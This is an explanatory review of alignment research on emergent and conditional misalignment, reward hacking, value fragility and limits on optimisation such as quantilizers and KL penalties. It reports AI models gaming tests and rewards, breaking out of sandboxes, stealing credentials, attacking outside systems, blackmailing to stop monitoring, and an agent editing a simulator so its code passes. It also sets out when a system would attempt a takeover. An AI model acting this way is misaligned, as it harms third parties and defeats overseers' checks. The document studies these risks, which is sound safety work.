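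Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character who would give them, along with that character's other habits. Their interventions are good evidence that the feature influences the behaviour, but don't rule out other causes. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, still describe the explanation as contested.

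Emergent misalignment makes it hard to put an upper limit on the harm from a training error. The guarantee in the first section, that an error of at most e in every score causes a loss of at most 2e, requires a limit on the error for every option. A developer who checks the coding data has no such limit for answers about history or medicine, because training on one subject changes the network that answers questions about all of them.

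### How much bad data is enough

Wang and colleagues also varied the share of bad answers in a dataset of 6,000. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of secure code. The results differ so much that no single percentage can serve as a safe limit.

| Bad data | Mixed with | Test questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | Ordinary | Misalignment appears at 25% bad data |
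| Insecure code | Secure code | Ordinary | Mild misalignment appears at 75% |
| Insecure code | Helpful conversations | Ordinary | At most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned, even at 90% |
| Insecure code | Helpful conversations | Answer formatted as code | Misalignment present at 5%; 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers misaligned at 20% |

The last two rows describe the same experiment with different instructions at test time. In the final row, the researchers told the model to put its answer inside Python code, a format that resembled the insecure training examples. Its misaligned answers extended beyond coding subjects. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment because a cue from the training data brings out the broad misbehaviour.

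They found the same pattern with recipes. When 20 per cent of the training recipes were poisonous fish dishes and the rest were safe dishes without fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user complained of boredom on a road trip.

Internal measurements may give an earlier warning. Wang and colleagues saw the morally dubious feature become more active when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their ordinary tests. But they already knew which feature to watch, so an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour would be harder to detect.

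The quality of individual examples matters as well as their number. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) traces misaligned behaviour to particular training examples and concludes that sorting data into good and bad is too simple. Some harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that a model fine-tuned on crude but harmless preferences gave misaligned answers in 47 of 1,039 coherent replies, or 4.5 per cent. Another team had reported 4.0 per cent for a model fine-tuned on insecure code. At such low rates, the cause may be a general weakening of safety training or ability rather than a malicious character.

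Domingues and colleagues tested the effect more carefully, using eight open models, 13 datasets and 3,202 test items. They left out test items on the same subject as the training data and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including sycophancy and deception. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained comparison models on the same questions with good answers. These models showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused most of the change. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour differed greatly in the kinds they showed, so a single percentage is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The researchers trained each combination only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

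### Cheating that stays close to the reward

A developer is unlikely to deliberately train a model on thousands of insecure programs. A more common error is to set a task that the model can pass without doing the work, for instance by changing the test that checks its code. Exploiting such flaws is called reward hacking, and reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour because it earns reward.

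In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of what this can do to a large model. Its researchers trained Hacker-Opus, a model the size of the company's Opus models, on 80 of its training environments that they knew to be exploitable. They regarded the run as a plausible stand-in for real training done without serious efforts to prevent cheating.

In simulated security exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. In one exercise, it attacked a third party's systems even after describing them as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The version before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack, so the training is the likely cause.

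The misbehaviour was severe, but it had a narrow purpose. The model's written reasoning showed a strong desire for a high score, and the model appeared well behaved in tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond the task. By contrast, Betley and colleagues' models gave malicious answers to casual questions when there was nothing to gain.

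Other work supports the idea that reward hacking can teach a model to pursue reward more generally. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds that models trained to cheat became substantially more reward-seeking, and that reward-seeking also rose during a production training run. In Wang and colleagues' study, a model trained to cheat on real coding problems scored zero on the main test of misalignment, though it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

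Reward hacking has had broader effects in some smaller models. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, and the models that learned to cheat ended up doing so almost every time. Those models became more willing to frame a colleague for breaking the law or to use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Models trained on a version without the loopholes did not show this increase.

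In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute found that open models reliably learned to cheat, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and runs.

### What might explain the difference

The training method may matter. Betley and colleagues trained their models to imitate answers from another source, whereas Hacker-Opus learned from its own attempts. But reinforcement learning doesn't prevent broad misalignment by itself. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong advice, it also became broadly misaligned, and the effect was stronger in a version without safety training. The starting model may therefore matter as much as the method.

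The apparent reason for the bad behaviour may also matter. Hiding a security flaw from a user suggests malice, whereas cheating on a test can suggest only a wish to pass. Jose and Stastny tested this by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but its misalignment score stayed close to the scores of models that had never learned to. This is strong evidence that how a model interprets cheating affects what else it learns.

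Changing the model's stated opinion of reward hacking beforehand did not reduce misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as useful and acceptable. The model's answers then favoured reward hacking, even when challenged. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

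Telling a model that bad behaviour is acceptable can also leave conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, with an instruction asking for wrong answers. When they repeated that instruction at test time, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6 per cent of the time. The rate was 11.6 per cent when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, which suggests that learning from its own output reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. These experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so they don't show how often the problem would occur in a model like Hacker-Opus.

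The two lines of research may also differ less than they seem. A grader could be the cue that brings out misbehaviour in Hacker-Opus, much as code formatting does in the models of Dubiński and colleagues. However, Hacker-Opus misbehaves to raise its score, while those models gain nothing from misbehaving. Testing both kinds of model on the same questions, with and without a grader and with and without cues from training, would help distinguish the explanations.

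Neither Betley and colleagues nor the Anthropic study shows how many flawed tasks a large, otherwise careful training run can contain before serious misbehaviour appears. The insecure-code dataset consisted entirely of bad examples, and Anthropic deliberately chose exploitable environments. The April update differs from both because its error was in the balance between reward signals.

### Testing for misbehaviour that depends on context

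More training on good data can repair much of the visible damage. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well, although the model was then more likely to keep writing insecure code.

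A repaired model can still fail when the right cue appears. Dubiński and colleagues gave their misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of helpful conversation, and it then passed the ordinary tests. With the code format, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned. Most testers would not know which format to try, and at that rate even one who guessed it and sampled 100 answers would find no misaligned answers about two times in three.

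Hacker-Opus poses a similar problem, since its researchers found it very hard to recognise as misaligned from standard behavioural tests. They tentatively concluded that reward hacking in training could have contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked computer systems without permission. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. Its audits before release had not indicated such severe misalignment. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted targets.

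## The argument that a slightly wrong objective ends in catastrophe

OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which limited the harm from the error in its rewards. An older argument in AI safety is about a system so capable that nobody could withdraw or correct it. According to this argument, the system's objective would have to match human values almost exactly, because strongly optimising a slightly different objective would destroy nearly everything people care about.

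Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the argument in *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky claims that any future not shaped by goals that inherit human morality in detail "will contain almost nothing of worth". The essay leaves much of the reasoning to earlier posts, but the argument seems to have four premises:

1. Human values have many parts.
2. Any objective that people give to a machine will omit or distort some of those parts.
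3. Strong optimisation drives the omitted parts to extremes.
4. A world with those parts at their extremes is worth almost nothing.

Each of Yudkowsky's examples leaves out a single value. A mind without the human dislike of repetition might replay one excellent experience for ever. A mind that valued feelings but not their causes might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky was unsure whether this is possible. The essay claims that more than one such omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

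### Values and the means to them

An article on the *complexity of value* states the first premise in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. On this view, no short program captures what people want. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly intelligent system could pursue almost any goal. That thesis could be true even if good outcomes had a short description, but giving a machine the right goal might then be easy.

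The list of values may be shorter than it looks, because people want some things only as a means to others. When Stuart Armstrong used autonomy as an example in *On the fragility of values*, one reader replied that autonomy mostly helps people get other things. If so, a capable system would provide autonomy wherever it was useful, even if the objective didn't mention it. Others answered that they value autonomy for its own sake.

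The opposite mistake is to reward a means as if it were an end. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), a system receives a reward of M for reaching a goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The objective is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage. If M is 100 and the wait lasts 1,000 steps, pursuing the goal yields about 0.1 per step, while staying at the intermediate stage yields 5, so the system stays there and never reaches the goal.

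### What one omission costs

How much an omission matters depends on how the parts of value combine. Armstrong imagines a true objective, U, that equals the amount of whichever good is scarcest among a hundred, such as friendship, love and autonomy. A second objective, V, is the same but leaves out autonomy.

Suppose there are 100 units of resources, and the amount of each good equals the resources spent on it. The best plan under U spends 1 unit on each good, so U is 1. The best plan under V spends nothing on autonomy and about 1.01 units on each of the others. This raises V by 1 per cent and lowers U to zero.

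With a different rule for combining the goods, the same omission does almost no harm. If total value is the sum of the square roots of the hundred amounts, the best plan still allocates 1 unit to each good and scores 100. Leaving out autonomy reduces the total to 99 × √(100/99), or about 99.5, a loss of 0.5%.

Neither rule is a realistic account of human values. A reader objected that Armstrong's rule would forbid a change that multiplied nearly every good a thousandfold if it slightly reduced the scarcest one. Yudkowsky's claim requires only that a few goods are so important that nothing else has value without them. Consciousness is a strong candidate, since friendship and pleasure seem to require it. Variety is a weaker candidate, since the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on this debate, mentions friends who would be content with a universe that repeated the best experiences.

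Armstrong also argues that V is not really close to U. Their written definitions differ by one item in a hundred, but in the world that maximises V, V is 1.01 and U is zero. He contrasts this with adding an error W to U, where W is always between 0 and 1. A system that maximises U + W loses at most 1 unit of U, for the same reason as the 2e bound in the first section. This loss is harmless if 1 unit is a small part of what is at stake. An objective is therefore safe if its error is small for every outcome, but not necessarily if only the error in its wording is small.

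### Why strong optimisation might reach extremes

A system may produce something it doesn't aim for. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that the modern world makes a lot of carbon dioxide as a by-product. Armstrong replied that this is unusual, because industry mass-produces only a few of all possible molecules.

Carlsmith describes a more general argument, which researchers call extremal Goodhart. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Two objectives may agree closely in familiar situations, but the agreement can break down when a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range of possibilities. The possibility that scores highest on one objective may then be no better than a random choice on the other, and a random arrangement of matter contains almost nothing that people value.

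Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a proof, because it doesn't explain when or why the agreement breaks down. It also doesn't specify how different the objectives must be, so it seems to apply to differences between people's values too. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They agree about most everyday choices, but under extreme optimisation one group might fill the universe with bliss and the other might empty it of life. Carlsmith still expects that many people would create a far better future than a machine with an arbitrary goal. If that is right, some differences in values are harmless even under strong optimisation, and anyone making the argument has to show that a machine's errors would not be harmless too.

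### Learned objectives

Katja Grace, whose doubts Carlsmith cites, has pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples show a very specific kind of slightly wrong objective, one that omits a value completely, as somebody writing a list might do. Developers now train systems on large amounts of data, which leads to different mistakes. A person describing a face from memory might forget to mention nostrils, but a model trained on photographs will usually draw them.

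This is a good reason to doubt that a learned objective would lack something as prominent as consciousness or variety, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when that objective is optimised. Drawing a typical face is easier than recognising every image that isn't a face, and an image designed to get the highest possible score from a face detector may look nothing like one. For optimisation to go well, the objective must be right about the highest-scoring possibilities, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

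In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate an objective must be to exclude every catastrophic error. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, and training guarantees only that the machine's scores differ from human values in at most a stated share of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong score can be catastrophic, because it can give the worst state the highest score.

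One example is a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People value three of the settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains collide, at 0. A machine that assigns the same values to the first three but 1.0 to the collision has three of the four values right and will still choose the collision. If people rated some settings as perfect, it would take more errors for the machine to choose the collision, because it would also have to undervalue those settings.

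The theorem shows only that such an error is possible. If training gave one randomly chosen setting a random score between 0 and 1, the machine would choose the collision only about one time in 40. The danger grows with the number of settings. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent means about 1,000 wrong scores. If those scores are random, about 100 will exceed 0.9, and the optimiser will pick the highest. The chance of a collision then depends on how many settings are dangerous.

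### Correction and control

Fragility matters much less if people can correct the objective. Another reader of Armstrong's essay compared instilling values to taking down a 12-digit phone number. Someone who hears all the digits once before writing any down will probably make a mistake. Writing each digit as it comes is more reliable, and being able to ask for corrections is more reliable still. On this view, fragility comes from trying to specify everything in one attempt.

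The outcome of a slightly wrong objective depends on whether people can correct the system faster than its influence grows. Companies and governments already pursue goals that differ from the public's, and laws, competition and social pressure limit the damage. AI systems might face similar limits if they gained influence gradually. If one system gained control suddenly, its errors could become permanent.

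Carlsmith is wary of judging people or machines by what they would do with complete control of the future. Fragility concerns how good the future would be once a system had that control, which is separate from whether the system would try to take it. Even a system with excellent values might want control to do more good, unless its values also opposed taking it.

The two questions are connected when an attempt to take control could fail. Suppose a system values the future it would create at 100, a future under human control at h and a failed attempt at 0. If it cares only about these results, an attempt is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds h per cent. If the system values a human future almost as much as its own, h might be 99, and it would need to be almost certain of success. If a human future is nearly worthless to it, h might be 1, and a chance just above 1 per cent would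 be enough. A system certain to succeed would have a reason to try either way, so the argument for expecting a takeover doesn't always depend on fragility.

### Omitted features under limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical version of the premise that optimisation drives omitted values to extremes. It models a world with several attributes, each of which people want more of, but resources are too limited to raise all of them indefinitely. A machine receives a proxy objective that increases with some of the attributes and ignores the others.

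If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy ignores must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an ignored attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that recommends content. People value the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of these four amounts can add up to at most 100, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The starting values below are invented.

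| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Best balance | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first because revenue and engagement start low. Further optimisation then does harm, and the final state is worse than the first. The total is still 14.1, about 70 per cent of the best possible.

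The loss can be unlimited only if the omitted attributes can fall much further. For example, suppose value equals 2 − e^(−a) − e^(−k), the proxy includes a but omits k, and a + k cannot exceed 2. Value is highest, at 1.26, when a and k are both 1. Maximising a instead gives a value of 0.86 if k can't fall below zero, but about −146 if k can fall to −5.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes the world below any given level of value, however low, if some ignored attribute can fall far enough. Mathematically, the first condition requires the possible states above any given level of value to form a compact set, one that is closed and bounded. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that without this compactness condition, optimising some incomplete proxy need not have that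 effect. Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition, because each further gain in the proxy then requires a larger sacrifice elsewhere.

The theorem assumes that nobody changes the proxy. In the recommendation example, somebody who checked the results regularly could stop the system when total value reached 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates to the proxy can guarantee improvement if the machine changes the world slowly enough and never wastes resources. Each update should include the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. If the machine could waste resources, even a brief run could do great damage for a tiny gain, so the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once.

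Another remedy is to require the machine to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. Combining this with regular updates leads to the best possible state if returns diminish in the right way. But a designer who forgot an attribute when writing the proxy may also forget to protect it, and regular updates work only if the machine lets people make them.

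The model also covers only proxies that leave attributes out. Cross and colleagues cite Neth's (2026) criticism that simplified proxies which respond to every attribute are equally worth studying. In their own model, they find a condition under which these proxies can be catastrophic too, so including every attribute is not always enough to prevent catastrophe.

### How much information a safe objective needs

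In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell an agent. They study objectives that score outcomes regardless of how the agent achieved them. The designer fixes the objective in advance, and a highly capable agent learns how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected score.

Marklund and colleagues compare two ways of acting without information about human values. A robot with an untrained controller will probably fall over and do little harm, because it hasn't learned to do anything else. A highly capable robot that maximises an arbitrary objective could rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold v, which lies between the higher value of the first robot's behaviour and the lower value of the second's.

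Their first theorem gives a lower limit on the information, in bits, that a safe objective must contain about human values:

information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the greatest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability v and one that lands heads with probability ε. ε is roughly the value a capable agent achieves with an arbitrary objective, and a smaller ε makes D larger.

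The division by p accounts for the designer not knowing which outcomes will be possible. A given good outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the objective has to rank outcomes such that the highest-ranked possible one is good, whichever ones are possible. This is like a list of contingency plans, which must be longer if each plan is less likely to be feasible.

If v is 0.5 and ε is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Developers already train models on far more data than that, so these figures alone would not make a safe objective impractical. But Marklund and colleagues estimate that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, a full record of one outcome might take terabytes, and a designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes.

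That estimate is uncertain because a designer doesn't have to describe an outcome completely to identify a safe one. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough. A terabyte is necessary only if safe outcomes are extremely rare. They might be, since most possible terabyte-long records are noise, but a designer could exclude noise with a short rule.

The first theorem doesn't allow for such rules because it treats the value of each outcome as independent of all the others. A second theorem allows outcomes to fall into groups whose members have equal value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this need not reduce the information by much, because similar outcomes may all be possible or all impossible. But if each outcome's feasibility is independent, a group of a billion outcomes, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least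 one that is. Dividing by p then multiplies the information by only 1.6 instead of a billion. The theorem therefore gives conditions that would make a safe objective impractical to specify, but doesn't show that human values meet them.

In one example, a coding agent for an electricity grid receives a reward for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. Each change raises the score and makes a catastrophic blackout more likely. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but would still have to anticipate every other trick.

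Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, these results don't cover objectives that people correct along the way. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of, or learn from feedback while it worked. They also leave open whether the results apply to the usual practice of training a model for a limited time and then deploying it unchanged. Such a model may not be maximising any fixed objective.

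### Quantilizers

A designer can limit how strongly the machine optimises the objective instead of perfecting the objective itself. Cross and colleagues draw this lesson from their results and mention the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best options instead of always taking the top one.

A quantilizer starts from a reference distribution over actions, such as those a person might take, and a fraction q. It ranks the actions by the proxy and keeps the highest-ranked ones that together make up a share q of the distribution. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If several actions tie at the cut-off, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in the same proportions.

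The limit on harm has a short proof. Let P(a) be the reference probability of action a, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and h(a) its harm, which is never negative. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total reference probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. All other actions get zero. For every action, therefore,

Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q.

Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all actions gives

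expected harm under Q ≤ (expected harm under P) / q.

If q is 0.01 and the reference distribution has an expected harm of one in a million, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most one in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if all the harmful actions are in the top 1 per cent by proxy score. If harm is unrelated to the proxy score, the expected harm stays at one in a million. The limit holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the proxy.

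*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random choice is very likely to be safe even if nobody has inspected the apples. A maximiser could do much worse, because it would choose the rotten apple if that apple scored highest.

### Weaknesses of quantilizers

The guarantee depends on knowing how harmful the reference distribution is. If c is its expected harm and r is the most harm the designer will accept, q must be at least c/r. *Embedded Agency* points out that it isn't clear how to estimate c or choose r. To be 95 per cent confident that disasters occur less than once in a million actions, a designer would need about three million trials without one. If the true rate were one in 100, the guarantee would put no useful limit on the disaster rate of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward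 Channel* (2017) leaves open whether a quantilising agent could adjust its own threshold as it learned.

A reference distribution based on human behaviour can also be less safe than it looks. Some of the people who score highest on a measure of success may have cheated. An action that is harmless when one person takes it may be dangerous when millions of copies of a machine take it.

Risks also accumulate over repeated choices, as the safety filter's errors did over many drafts. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 10,000 independent choices is 63 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the reference distribution.

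The problem is worse when harm requires several steps. Suppose a disaster happens only if a system takes three particular actions in a row, each with a reference probability of one in 100. The reference distribution causes the disaster once in a million runs. A quantilizer that chooses each step separately with q = 0.01 could take all three actions every time, if each one has the highest score at its step. Applying the quantilizer once to complete plans would limit the risk to one in 10,000, but the system would have to choose the whole plan in advance.

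Limiting optimisation also reduces performance. If proxy scores follow a normal distribution, actions in the top 1 per cent average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million actions scores about 4.9. Lowering q to 0.001 raises the quantilizer's average to 3.4, but also raises its limit on harm tenfold. A quantilizer is also unlikely to find a solution that the reference distribution almost never produces, such as a treatment that no doctor would think of.

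### Why a small KL divergence can still permit disaster

The KL penalty also keeps a system close to a reference distribution, but it limits an average over all responses, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become. The difference matters most when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* defines errors as heavy-tailed when the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

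The proof that the KL penalty can fail uses a large error threshold t. It constructs a policy that gives responses with errors above t a total probability of c/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. These responses raise the average proxy reward by roughly c or more, whatever t is. As t grows, the policy produces them less often, and if the errors are heavy-tailed, its KL divergence from the reference shrinks towards zero.

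The table shows this for c = 10. The reference probability of an error above t is 1/t² in the heavy-tailed case and e^(−t) in the light-tailed case.

| Error, t | New frequency | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

When errors in the reward have light tails, extreme errors are so rare in the reference distribution that the policy incurs a large penalty for making them more common. With heavy tails, the policy can get the same increase in reward for almost no penalty.

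In the first row, the policy has made the extreme responses 10,000 times as likely, from one in a million to one in 100. If all of them are disasters, the risk of disaster has risen by the same factor, although the KL divergence is only 0.08. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would have limited the risk to one in 10,000. Coverage control would have detected the change, since its measure, χ², would be about 100.

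*Catastrophic Goodhart* uses "catastrophic" to mean that true quality ends up no better than the reference model's, not that the model causes a disaster. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty leads to ever better responses. But according to the paper, real reward models probably violate the independence assumption.

They also looked for extreme errors directly, by searching for the text that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha would score highest. Producing the best text they found once in every 100 responses would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Exploiting this reward model that way would therefore take a large KL divergence for a small gain in reward. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one search method, and a different reward model could have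 heavier tails.

### The right amount of capability

Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting how strongly an agent optimises can make a poor objective useful. They start from a reference distribution that is uniform over the policies that look best without any knowledge of the particular environment or the designer's values. The agent then maximises its expected proxy reward, with a KL penalty of weight 1/λ for departing from this distribution, so a larger λ means stronger optimisation. However little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some positive λ give a better expected result than the reference distribution. The theorem requires only that some of the reference policies are sometimes better than others. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law, because some optimisation is needed for any benefit, but too much leads to catastrophe.

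A small example shows why a limited amount of optimisation helps. Suppose there are 1,000 policies, all equally likely at first. Of these, 499 have a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0, 500 have a true value of 0.6 and a proxy score of 1, and the last, a disaster, has a true value of −1 and a proxy score of 2. The proxy ranks every policy correctly except the disaster, which it puts first. Under the KL penalty, each policy's probability is proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). The table also shows a quantilizer for comparison.

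| Method | Average true value |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.499 |
| KL penalty, λ = 1 | 0.540 |
| KL penalty, λ = 2 | 0.556 |
| KL penalty, λ = 3 | 0.532 |
| KL penalty, λ = 10 | −0.96 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.597 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.001 | −1 |

At first, optimisation mainly moves probability from the policies worth 0.4 to those worth 0.6, because these policies are so numerous. As λ increases, the disaster's higher score matters more than its rarity. The quantilizer does better at its best setting because it can exclude all the poor policies while making the disaster only twice as likely.

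The theorem guarantees that a good setting exists for some proxy, but it doesn't provide a way to find that setting or predict how large the gain will be. In the example, the proxy reward keeps rising as λ goes from 2 to 10, so a designer who saw only the proxy would not know that the true value was falling. Early stopping, another common way to limit optimisation, has the same difficulty, because somebody has to decide when to stop. A designer could increase λ gradually and measure the true value at each step, but at λ = 2 the system already picks the disaster about once in 78 choices, so this method won't work if a single disaster is unacceptable.
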